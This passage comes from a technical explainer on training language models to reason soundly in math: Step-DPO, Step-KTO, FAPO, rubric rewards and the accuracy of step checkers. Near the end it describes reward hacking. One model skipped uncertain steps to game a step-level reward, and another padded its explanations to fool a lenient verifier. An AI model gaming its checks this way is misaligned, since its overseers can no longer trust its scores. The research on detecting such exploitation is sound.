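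| Chosen | Rejected | $f_w - f_l$ for F | $f_w - f_l$ for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 correct answers | 50 wrong answers | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 25 sound responses | 50 wrong answers | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 25 sound responses | 50 wrong answers and 25 flawed positives | −0.40 | −0.27 |
| 25 sound responses | 25 flawed positives | −0.40 | −0.60 |

Dropping the flawed positives removes the upward push on G and leaves a small downward push, because G also appears in five wrong answers. Moving the flawed positives to the rejected side pushes G down directly, and most strongly when they are the only rejected answers. But those pairs don't penalize the 25 wrong answers with other errors, so a developer would still need ordinary pairs.

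The two methods differ most for a shortcut that always gives the right answer. After dropping, the shortcut appears in no pair, so the first update leaves its probability unchanged. Its probability may fall later as sound responses become more likely, but only demoting lowers it directly.

Dropping pairs whose chosen response is unsound has a larger effect in recipes that include the likelihood term, because that term then no longer reinforces F or G.

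Both methods need at least one sound response to a problem, and hard problems often have none. In the earlier made-up example, the model reasons soundly on 5% of its attempts at a hard problem and gives the correct answer on 14.5%. With eight samples, 71% of such problems yield a pair based on final answers, but only 34% yield one with a sound chosen response. With 30 samples, the figures are 99% and 79%. Dropping flawed positives therefore also makes the training set easier, which could change the model's accuracy. Demoting them partly offsets the lost pairs, because a problem with eight correct answers can now yield a pair if some of the reasoning is sound and some is flawed.

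### Pairs of two correct responses

A sound response and a flawed positive have the same final answer, so a preference between them depends entirely on the reasoning. Evidence on these pairs is mixed. Zhang's model learned very little from them on GSM8K. Ganguly and colleagues had more success when they rejected correct answers with weak solver support. However, their rejected traces also included failures, so the gain does not come from pairs of correct responses alone.

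Part of the difficulty may be that a flawed positive and a sound solution often share most of their text. Razin and colleagues linked such similarity to likelihood displacement, so a sound solution could lose probability during training even though it is the preferred response.

In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of correct responses to train a model that judges images and videos. The model compares two generated images, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. For each comparison, they sampled two judgments. If only one matched the human label, it became the chosen response. If both matched, GPT-5.2 picked the one with better reasoning, and people verified its choices. If neither matched, they discarded the pair.

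Pairs of correct judgments are a natural fit for comparing two images, because a blind guess is right half the time. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the full set of pairs improved its scores on four tests by 1.7 to 3.1 points over supervised training alone. The meaning of the "Both correct" row in the published comparison is unclear. If it describes training without the pairs of correct judgments, those pairs added 0.8 to 1.9 points to what the others achieved. If it describes training with only those pairs, they added 0.5 to 1.2 points by themselves. Either way, the gain in accuracy was modest. GPT-5.2 ranked the reasoning by how well it adapted to the image and the prompt, not by whether each step was valid.

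Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, built a verifier that could demote math solutions that were preferred for their correct answers despite flawed reasoning. It scores each solution for six kinds of error, including contradictions between steps, missing steps and a wrong final answer. A combined "absurdity" score leaves out the final answer and gives the most weight to logical consistency (0.35) and structure (0.30), so a solution with the right answer can still score as badly flawed. The method looks for rejected responses that are close to correct but have high absurdity scores.

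However, some of these scores measure how closely a solution resembles a reference solution. The verifier lines up the two solutions step by step and penalises steps that have no match, so a sound solution that uses an unusual method could end up on the rejected side of a pair. Lu and colleagues report higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH than with randomly selected DPO pairs, across three families of 1.5-billion-parameter models, but higher accuracy alone doesn't establish that the verifier demoted the right solutions.

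### Step-DPO

In Step-DPO, the unit of comparison is a single step. Let $s_{<k}$ be the steps before the first error in a solution, $s_l$ the wrong step that follows, and $s_w$ a correct step that could have followed instead. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right].$$

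This is the DPO loss with the shared opening moved into the prompt, so training does not lower the probability of the sound steps before the error. Lai and colleagues saw penalizing those steps as the main weakness of rejecting whole solutions. They built about 10,000 pairs in three stages.

1. The model solves problems with known answers, following a prompt that makes it number its steps. The developer keeps only the solutions with wrong answers.
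2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model writes several new continuations from the steps before the error. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step.

In the jacket problem, the true remark that a quarter of the original price is 20 dollars would pass the check in stage 2, even though it caused the largest drop in step value. The rejected step would be the next one, which contains the mistake.

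Stage 2 of Step-DPO checks the validity of steps only in solutions with wrong answers, so it misses errors in solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The chosen step comes from a continuation selected by its final answer, so it could be the start of a shortcut. Lai and colleagues allow for a further check that removes invalid chosen steps.

Without that further check, finding the first error in wrong solutions does not stop training from reinforcing a successful shortcut such as G. Suppose the model chooses its method right after the shared opening, and F or G is the first error wherever it appears. Then 40% of the rejected steps, which come from wrong answers, are F and 10% are G. If nobody checks the chosen steps, 20% of them are F and 30% are G, so training pushes G up exactly as ordinary answer-based pairs do. If a checker removes the invalid chosen steps, the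 result is the same as dropping flawed positives, with a push of −0.40 on F and −0.10 on G.

Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO with ordinary DPO on MATH, using 5,000 training pairs for each.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference between the methods on the smaller model could be chance, but the 1.6-point difference on the larger model is more convincing. Ordinary DPO also did not separate chosen from rejected responses well in held-out pairs, and the margin between them soon stopped growing.

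The source of the chosen steps also seemed to matter. The smaller model reached 55.8% with steps it had written itself and 55.1% with GPT-4's corrections, even though GPT-4's were presumably at least as likely to be valid. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained model being unlikely to write GPT-4's steps itself, but a gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence.

In one of their examples, training changed little besides the faulty step. The problem asks how many whole numbers $t$ have a square root between 2 and 3.5. Before training, the 72-billion-parameter model correctly found that $t$ lies between 4 and 12.25, but then excluded 12, stating falsely that it is not less than 12.25. After training, it wrote almost the same solution but included 12, which gives the correct count of 8. The sentence about 12 still begins with "However", although it no longer excludes the number.

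### Learning to correct a wrong step

Later gains from Step-DPO have been small. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applied it to seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K.

The paper adds a second stage, Self-Fix Step-DPO, that teaches the model to correct errors it has already made. The prompt contains the sound opening and the wrong step. The rejected response is the original solution's continuation. The chosen one starts with a phrase such as "The previous step is incorrect" and continues with the correct step. This required no new annotation, because 8,416 of these pairs came from the existing Step-DPO dataset. In a variant, GPT-4o also explains the error before the correction.

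Training with both stages raised accuracy over the original models by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, or 1.4 and 0.9 with GPT-4o's explanations. A response that corrects its error is not a flawed positive, so this training could lower the flawed share even if the model made just as many errors. The paper reported accuracy and self-correction but not the flawed share. The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged only 33% of its wrong steps, or 36% with the explanations. Two earlier methods flagged more, 50% and 55%, but produced fewer correct answers.

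One of the paper's examples of success is a flawed positive. The problem asks for the maximum of $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2$ when the four numbers are nonnegative and add up to 1. The answer is 1, reached when one number is 1 and the others are 0. The model cited the inequality between the quadratic and arithmetic means, which proves that the sum of squares is *at least* 1/4, but wrote that it is *at most* 1. That bound is true but does not follow from the inequality. The model then calculated a maximum of 1/4, called that step incorrect, and gave the upper bound, 1, as its answer without showing that any four numbers reach it. This response would pass an answer check, and a reader looking for self-correction might accept it too.

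### The Step-KTO loss

Step-DPO trains on only the first wrong step in each solution. Full-Step-DPO (Xu and colleagues) and Step-KTO (Lin and colleagues) extend training to all the steps. Full-Step-DPO takes its step scores from final answers, whereas Step-KTO uses judgments of whether each step is valid.

Step-KTO adds a second part to the KTO loss, with the same form but applied to steps. Let $\rho(s_h)$ be the log-ratio of step $h$, given the problem and the earlier steps. The loss on that step is

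$$\ell_{\text{step}}(s_h) = \begin{cases} \lambda'_D \, \big(1 - \sigma(\beta' \, [\rho(s_h) - z'_0])\big) & \text{for a valid step} \\ \lambda'_U \, \big(1 - \sigma(\beta' \, [z'_0 - \rho(s_h)])\big) & \text{for an invalid step} \end{cases}$$

and the full loss is

$$L_{\text{Step-KTO}} = L_{\text{KTO}} + \mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{step}}(s_h)].$$

The weights $\lambda'_D$ and $\lambda'_U$, the factor $\beta'$ and the reference point $z'_0$ do the same jobs as in KTO, but for single steps.

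The two parts of the loss conflict on a flawed positive. Its answer is right, so the KTO part pushes up every step, including the invalid one, while the step part pushes the invalid one down. The net effect on the invalid step depends on the relative weight of the two parts. Suppose all the $\lambda$ weights are equal, $\beta' = \beta$, and each response has ten steps. At the start of training, every mark then gives a push of the same basic size. Shortcut G gets 15 upward pushes from correct answers and 5 downward ones from wrong answers, a net of +10. The step checker marks G invalid in all 20 responses, which contributes −20, so G falls if the two kinds of mark count equally.

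But the published formula averages the KTO part over responses and the step part over steps. With ten steps per response, each step mark counts a tenth as much. The step marks contribute only −2, so training still pushes G up, by a net +8. A developer can fix this by giving the step part more weight, but adding step labels to an answer-based loss does not guarantee that a successful shortcut will become less common.

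### The Step-KTO experiment

Lin and colleagues came closest to directly testing step validity in preference-style training, because they compared Step-KTO with KTO and measured the flawed share of both. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which they first fine-tuned on the training data. They took the problems from NuminaMath, a large collection that ranges from elementary to competition mathematics, and removed synthetic subsets with unverified answers.

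In each round, the current model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a program checked the final answers. The researchers discarded the problem if all eight answers were right, and added the reference solution as a good example if none was. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then judged each step. It could consult the reference solution, but the steps did not have to match it. The researchers kept at most two good and two bad solutions per problem so that methods that require pairs could use the same number of examples. Training ran for three rounds, and the KTO runs differed only in having no step marks.

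To measure what share of the solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning, they prompted another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to look for the earliest error in each of these solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems.

| | KTO accuracy | Step-KTO accuracy | KTO flawed share | Step-KTO flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53.4% | 53.4% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Round 1 | 56.2% | 59.4% | 24.6% | 22.9% |
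| Round 2 | 59.4% | 63.6% | 22.6% | 20.8% |
| Round 3 | 60.6% | 63.2% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came without any step labels. Training with KTO on final answers alone lowered the flawed share by 6.2 percentage points, and adding step labels lowered it by only 1.2 more.

| | Correct answers | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 267 | 73 | 194 |
| KTO, round 3 | 303 | 64 | 239 |
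| Step-KTO, round 3 | 316 | 63 | 253 |

The two methods ended with almost the same number of flawed positives. Step-KTO had a lower flawed share because it produced 14 more sound solutions. These differences could be due to chance. The flawed shares differ by 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the accuracies differ by 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.1. Both models answered the same problems, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, but it would have to be several times smaller for the gap in flawed share to be distinguishable from chance.

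Step-KTO had the lower flawed share in all three rounds, but the rounds are not independent. Each starts from the previous round's model, so an early chance difference can persist. The accuracy advantage appears in more models. Step-KTO also beat KTO on MATH-500 with two 70-billion-parameter models, by 0.6 and 1.0 points, and on 40 competition problems the 8-billion-parameter model solved 19 with Step-KTO and 14 with KTO. The Step-KTO paper reports the flawed share only for the 8-billion-parameter model.

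The fall under plain KTO is the more interesting result, though at about 1.7 standard errors it is suggestive but not conclusive. The frequency rule predicts this fall if most invalid steps, like F, are more common in wrong solutions than in correct ones. The fall also fits poorly with the claim that answer labels generally spread bad reasoning. But the added reference solutions may have contributed, since they gave the model sound examples on the problems it could not solve. A run without them would show how much of the fall came from the answer labels.

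The judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, may also have reported errors that weren't there. It flagged errors in 27.3% of the starting model's solutions that reached the correct answer, while human experts found them in 18.8% of such solutions to MATH problems in ProcessBench. The solutions came from different models, so the starting model may really have made more errors. If some of the reported errors were false alarms, they would add a similar amount to every figure and hide part of any real difference between the methods.

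The experiment doesn't show whether training on ordinary preference pairs lowered the flawed share as KTO did. Lin and colleagues also trained the same model with the standard recipe of Pang and colleagues, Step-DPO and two other pairwise losses, but they reported only accuracy for these methods. The standard recipe scored 58.2% after one round and 55.4% after three, compared with 56.8% for one round of Step-DPO.

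### Filtering in supervised training

Supervised self-training has no rejected side, so a developer can drop flawed positives but can't move them to the rejected side. Dropping them should have a larger effect than it does in preference training, because fine-tuning, like the likelihood term, only teaches the model to reproduce its training responses. If those responses are all sound, fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to use G.

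The evidence that filtering by step validity reduces flawed reasoning is weak. Zhang's stricter filter did better than the answer filter on GSM8K, but Zhang used the same automatic checks to select the training data and to measure the result. Uesato and colleagues used human annotators. When the model had first learned from human-written solutions, they found almost the same share of flawed solutions for all three ways of selecting training solutions. Grade-school problems may produce too few correct answers with flawed reasoning for a filter to make a visible difference.

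### Penalising flawed positives in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives a developer finer control because a flawed positive can receive any reward between those for a wrong answer and a sound solution. Ding and colleagues' FAPO method sets this reward to 0, halfway between the two. The effect of this reward depends on how it compares with the group's average reward.

The table applies three possible rewards to the F and G example. A wrong answer always gets −1 and a sound solution gets 1.

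| Reward for a flawed positive | Average, all responses | Average, responses with F | Average, responses with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (answer only) | 0 | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| 0 (FAPO) | −0.25 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | −0.50 | −1 | −1 |

With the answer-only reward, responses with G score above average, so training encourages G. Under FAPO they score exactly average, so training has no net effect on G. Treating flawed positives as wrong answers discourages G from the start.

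Under FAPO, training encourages each flawed positive until sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, and discourages it afterwards. Ding and colleagues intended this change because they think flawed positives help a model reach correct answers before it can reason soundly. They support this by showing that flawed positives are most common on problems the model rarely solves, but that pattern would also appear if flawed positives were useless for learning. Their trial that treated flawed positives as wrong answers provides better support, since early progress in it was slow.

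Developers could apply the same idea to preference pairs by preferring sound responses to flawed positives. They would prefer flawed positives to wrong answers only when a problem has no sound response. This would keep the hardest problems in the training set, but training on those problems would still encourage G.

FAPO needs a detector fast enough to check responses throughout training. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for this on solutions with correct final answers, in which the larger Qwen3-32B had located any errors. They reduced the detector's reward when it placed an error far from where Qwen3-32B had found it. Otherwise, the detector could have earned full reward by guessing that a solution was flawed without locating the error.

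Mang and colleagues rewarded solutions according to a rubric, a list of criteria written for the specific problem. A model scores the whole solution against the rubric, and logical gaps lower the score even when the final answer is right. The researchers argue that general-purpose step checkers miss many subtle flaws because they lack criteria for the particular problem.

They gave models trained with rubric rewards and with answer-only rewards 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. The answer-only model reached the correct answer at least once on 57.9% of problems, and the rubric-trained model did so on 83.9%. Counting only correct answers with sound reasoning, the shares were 26.7% and 62.6%. So fewer than half of the problems that the answer-only model appeared to solve had a sound solution among its attempts, compared with about three-quarters for the rubric-trained model. AIME 2024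 has only 30 problems, but an increase from about 8 soundly solved problems to about 19 is more than a small statistical fluctuation.

Rubric rewards also reduced miracle steps by 71%, but these made up only 21 of the 131 flaws that annotators had classified in the answer-trained model. If the other five kinds of flaw had stayed as common as before, the total would have fallen by only about 11%.

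## What an imperfect step checker leaves behind

The earlier calculations for dropping and demoting flawed positives assumed a step checker that makes no mistakes. A real checker misses some flawed positives and rejects some sound responses. The detection rate $s$ is the fraction of flawed positives it flags, and the acceptance rate $c$ is the fraction of sound responses it accepts.

### The flawed share after filtering

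Let $r$ be the flawed share before filtering. A fraction $r(1-s)$ of the correct-answer responses are flawed positives that survive the filter, and a fraction $(1-r)c$ are sound responses that survive it. The flawed share afterwards is therefore

$$r' = \frac{r(1-s)}{r(1-s) + (1-r)c}.$$

The table uses a checker with $s = 0.7$ and $c = 0.9$. The first starting share comes from the model in the Step-KTO experiment, and the second comes from the Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench.

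| Flawed share before | Flawed share after | Correct-answer responses lost |
|---|---|---|
| 27.3% | 11.1% | 26% |
| 51.8% | 26.4% | 41% |

A checker that catches 70% of the flawed positives thus cuts the flawed share by much less than 70%. Filtering multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound responses by $(1-s)/c$, which is one third here. It lowers the flawed share only if the checker accepts a larger fraction of sound responses than of flawed ones. Catching more flawed responses also helps more than accepting more sound ones. In the second row, raising $s$ to 0.8 would lower the final share to 19%, while raising $c$ to 1 would lower it only to 24%.

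The lost responses matter most on hard problems, where few responses are sound. If a problem has only one sound response, the checker rejects it one time in ten. If there are five and the checker's mistakes are independent, it rejects all five once in 100,000 times. Applying the same checker to the earlier made-up example, with eight samples per problem, gives these results.

| Problem | Chance of a pair, unfiltered | Chance of a pair, filtered | Flawed share, unfiltered | Flawed share, filtered |
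|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 99% | 98% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Hard | 71% | 46% | 65.5% | 38.8% |

The flawed share of all chosen responses falls from 30% to 13%. About a fifth of that fall comes from hard problems dropping out of the training set rather than from cleaner responses. The imperfect checker keeps more than the 34% of hard problems that a perfect checker would keep, partly because it lets flawed positives through.

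### How accurate checkers are

ProcessBench gives a checker credit for an erroneous solution only if it identifies the first wrong step, and credit for a sound solution if it accepts every step. Accuracy on sound solutions is the acceptance rate $c$. Accuracy on erroneous solutions probably understates the detection rate, because a filter only needs to flag a solution, not locate the error. Zheng and colleagues published both figures for checkers available in 2024. In the table, PRM800K is a collection of about 800,000 human step labels.

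| Checker | Basis of its judgments | MATH: error located | MATH: sound accepted | Omni-MATH: error located | Omni-MATH: sound accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Continuations | 18.0% | 82.0% | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | Human labels | 48.0% | 90.1% | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 78.1% | 79.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 83.5% | 95.1% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

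Checkers trained on continuation labels did worst, which agrees with the controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues in 2025. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) improved on continuation labels across all four sets of problems by rewarding steps that move the model towards the reference answer. A flawed shortcut that reaches that answer would also be rewarded, so the new labels probably miss the same errors as continuation labels.

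More recent results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reported averages of 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, 84.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average of 84.7 means each of the two accuracies averages at least 73%. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 74.3 before training on PRM800K and 83.0 after, compared with 56.5 for the older Qwen2.5 checker trained on the same labels. Using a stronger model that reasons before judging therefore seems to matter more than the labels.

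The best models of 2026 did no better than o1-mini, which averaged 87.9 in 2024. The prompts differed, but the plateau probably also reflects the human labels. Experts often disagreed about where an error began, so the labels are partly arbitrary and no checker can match them perfectly.

### When the final answer is right

Most erroneous solutions in ProcessBench have wrong answers, which can help a checker detect the error. A flawed positive has a right answer, which might even make the checker more likely to accept its faulty steps. Training a checker on continuations builds in this bias toward solutions with right answers.

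Ding and colleagues tested checkers only on the ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers. They reported the detection rate and the fraction of flags that were right. The last column below is an estimate that assumes their test included all 1,700 of these solutions, 521 of them flawed.

| Checker | Detection rate | Flags that were right | Estimated acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 66.2% | 50.0% | 71% |
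| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | 97.9% | 69.4% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 91.0% | 74.3% | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted to reason | 90.8% | 85.1% | 93% |
| Ding and colleagues' 4B detector | 91.4% | 87.5% | 94% |

The better checkers evidently do not pass a solution just because its answer is right. At the rates in the last row, filtering would cut the share of flawed solutions from 51.8% to about 9%. The weaker checkers are often too strict, and Ding and colleagues found that they flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

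Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts with those of human annotators on 859 solutions with correct final answers. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 that the annotators considered flawed (97%) and accepted 462 of the 555 they considered sound (83%). About a quarter of its flags (93 of 388) were false alarms, although Mang and colleagues describe spurious accusations as very few. Discarding every flagged solution would have removed 45% of the set and reduced the flawed share from 35.4% to 1.9%. The 97% may somewhat overstate how well Gemini detects flaws, because Gemini had drafted the list of failure types that the annotators used, and the annotators could consult large models themselves.

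The prompt given to Gemini included the reference answer and an instruction to explain how a bad method could have led to it. That instruction probably makes a checker less likely to be swayed by a correct answer. None of these tests isolates the effect of the answer. Doing so would require showing a checker the same bad step in two solutions, one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong one.

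Proofs provide a related test, because they have no final answer that could reveal an error. The 4-billion-parameter checker trained on PRM800K, which did well on ProcessBench, accepted about 79% of proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad problems, although human graders considered only about 30% correct. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of incorrect proofs it rejected and the share of correct proofs it accepted, was 57.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing and 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. The PRM800K checker's figures imply that it caught only about a quarter of the incorrect proofs. A good ProcessBench score therefore does not guarantee good filtering on harder material.

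### Whether checkers punish self-correction

A checker might also discourage exploration. Self-corrected solutions are less tidy than direct ones, and a judge might prefer the direct ones.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, found that a model judge tended to prefer correct responses without backtracking. They sampled responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 50 MATH problems and 50 from LiveBench, a set of newer questions, then asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between a correct response that backtracked and a correct one that did not. With standard labelling instructions, it preferred the response without backtracking in 78% of the MATH pairs when the backtracking responses were long and the direct ones short. When the researchers took the shortest of each kind, the figure was still 72%. On LiveBench it was 56%, which could easily be chance with at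 most 50 pairs.

Outcome labels alone would not create this bias, because a response that backtracks to rescue a solution that would otherwise fail gets the right answer and can become the chosen one. Comparing two correct responses doesn't show this benefit, since neither needed rescuing in the end. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model cannot tell in advance when it will need to backtrack, so training against needless backtracking also suppresses the useful kind. Developers who demote one correct response in favour of another run this risk.

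But the experiment tested general preferences, not judgments of step validity. It also identified backtracking by phrases such as "Wait" and "However", which also appear in ordinary prose. A checker can follow a narrower rule, such as Mang and colleagues' instruction to disregard self-corrected errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to favour backtracking, though they did not test this.

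Ding and colleagues suggest that a correct answer that depends on long self-correction can count as a flawed positive, and their method gradually moved the model towards shorter, more direct solutions. That may save computation, but it goes beyond removing invalid reasoning. A checker's overall acceptance rate can also hide a tendency to reject sound self-corrected solutions. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of sound direct solutions and 70% of sound self-corrected ones, and the two are equally common. Its overall rate is a respectable 82.5%, but self-corrected solutions fall from 50% of the sound responses to 42% of those it accepts. Developers should therefore measure acceptance separately for responses that contain corrections.

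### Flaws that training learns to exploit

Filtering removes the flaws a checker recognises, so the flaws that remain are disproportionately the kinds it misses. In the example with flaw F and shortcut G, filtering with $s = 0.7$ and $c = 0.9$ reduces the 50 correct-answer responses to an average of 22.5 sound ones, 3 with F and 4.5 with G.

| Treatment of flagged responses | $f_w - f_l$ for F | $f_w - f_l$ for G |
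|---|---|---|
| No checker | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Dropped | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| Moved to the rejected side | −0.29 | −0.07 |

Dropping the flagged responses still leaves a small push in favour of G. The checker would have to catch about 81% of the responses with G to remove that push. Moving the flagged responses to the rejected side reverses it, but also penalises some sound solutions. If the checker detects G less often than F, both treatments work less well, and each new round starts with a model that uses G more.

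Ding and colleagues found direct evidence that models exploit such gaps in reinforcement learning. They rewarded each response for the proportion of its steps that came before the first detected error. The model learned to skip steps it was uncertain about, and its progress stalled. Leaving out a central derivation is itself a flaw, so the reward encouraged one of the faults the checker was supposed to remove.

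*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more precisely on a task outside mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, and a program could calculate exactly which of the request's ten features mattered. The researchers trained the model against various imperfect checkers while the exact program scored every response in the background.

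One checker rewarded explanations whose cited features were enough to determine the decision, and it did not penalize irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The checker's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact program raised the true score to 0.871. Checkers with random errors also did harm, but for the same amount of misranking, those that overrated responses did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. In a second implementation, overrating again did more damage than underrating, but the size of the damage was not reproduced.

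This supports choosing a strict checker over a lenient one, as the filtering formula does. An easy precaution is to measure, before training, how often a checker ranks a worse explanation above a better one. When Arunkumar and colleagues did this, a check of the decision alone made that error half the time, no better than chance, while the padding-prone checker made it 21% of the time and a Claude Haiku judge 9%. The model trained with the Haiku judge reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact program. That was a single run, so it shows only that a model judge can be safe to train against.

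Preference training on a fixed set of pairs should make it harder for the model to exploit the checker's mistakes, because the model cannot keep trying new responses on the checker. But the standard recipe samples and labels new responses in every round, so exploitation could still build up, though more slowly.

### Measuring the result with a similar model

If a developer measures the flawed share with the checker that filtered the data, the result is nearly worthless. In the first filtering example, 11.1% of the surviving responses are flawed, but the same checker would find none if its verdicts are consistent, because it has already accepted them all. A different checker from the same family may make many of the same mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls such a test circular.

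An independent checker can still give a misleading figure. If it has detection rate $s$ and acceptance rate $c$, the share of responses it flags is

$$m = rs + (1-r)(1-c).$$

At $s = 0.7$ and $c = 0.9$, the checker would give a flawed share of 16.7% when the true share is 11.1%, because false alarms outnumber missed flaws. The overestimate may be large in published results. Step-KTO's final flawed share of 19.9% was measured with QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrongly flagged 20.7% of the sound MATH solutions in ProcessBench. If it had the same false-alarm rate in the Step-KTO experiment, false alarms alone could explain the 19.9%.

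Mang and colleagues checked for favouritism by comparing Gemini's judgements with those of human annotators separately for each trained model. Gemini accepted 82.9% of the rubric-trained model's sound solutions and 83.7% of the answer-trained model's, so it did not favour the model trained on its own rubrics. Their count of failure types is less reassuring. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The count left out solutions to which Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, which is where flaws missed by the rubric would be.

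### Safeguards and what they cost

Human audits are the most direct safeguard, but the published ones are small. Ding and colleagues manually checked 20 correct-answer responses from each model on each of three tests. They found flaws in 15 of the ordinary model's 60 responses and 9 of the 60 from their own model. That agrees with their automatic judge, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

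A larger audit would be affordable. Annotators would need to read about 570 solutions from each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 27% to 20%. If two annotators each spent ten minutes on every solution, the work would take about 380 hours and cost roughly $10,500 at the $27.50 an hour that Mang and colleagues paid.

A second model judge may repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 200 proofs to check. Each model mislabelled between 20% and 30% of them. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of proofs mislabelled by all four would have been below one, but all four mislabelled the same 26. Some of those proofs may have wrong reference labels, but shared weaknesses in the models probably explain others.

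Repeated checks by one model can catch flaws that it notices only some of the time, but not flaws that it never recognises. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if a trained checker accepts it in all eight passes, and this pipeline clearly outscored GPT-5.5. Eight passes require eight times as much checking and reject more sound responses. If a checker accepts 90% of sound responses in each pass and its mistakes are independent, only 43% of sound responses would be accepted in all eight.

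Checking steps need not take up most of the computation in training. Ding and colleagues' detector increased training time by less than 20%. Mang and colleagues used one Gemini call per problem to write a rubric, then had a small trained model do the scoring. They estimated that having Gemini score every step separately would take about 200 calls per problem.

Formal proof checking leaves the judge the least discretion. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude models write each step of a proof both in prose and in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Lean checked the formal steps, and a second model call judged whether the two versions matched and whether any error was in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. This produced 152,000 step labels without human annotation.

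In an audit of the unfiltered data, Claude Opus 5 disputed the label on only one of the 52 proofs marked correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 marked incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that mostly came from Lean code. Opus still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest remaining types. Passing Lean's check is therefore a good reason to choose a response, but failing it is a weak reason to penalise one. The method also needs a formal statement of the problem, which most training problems lack.
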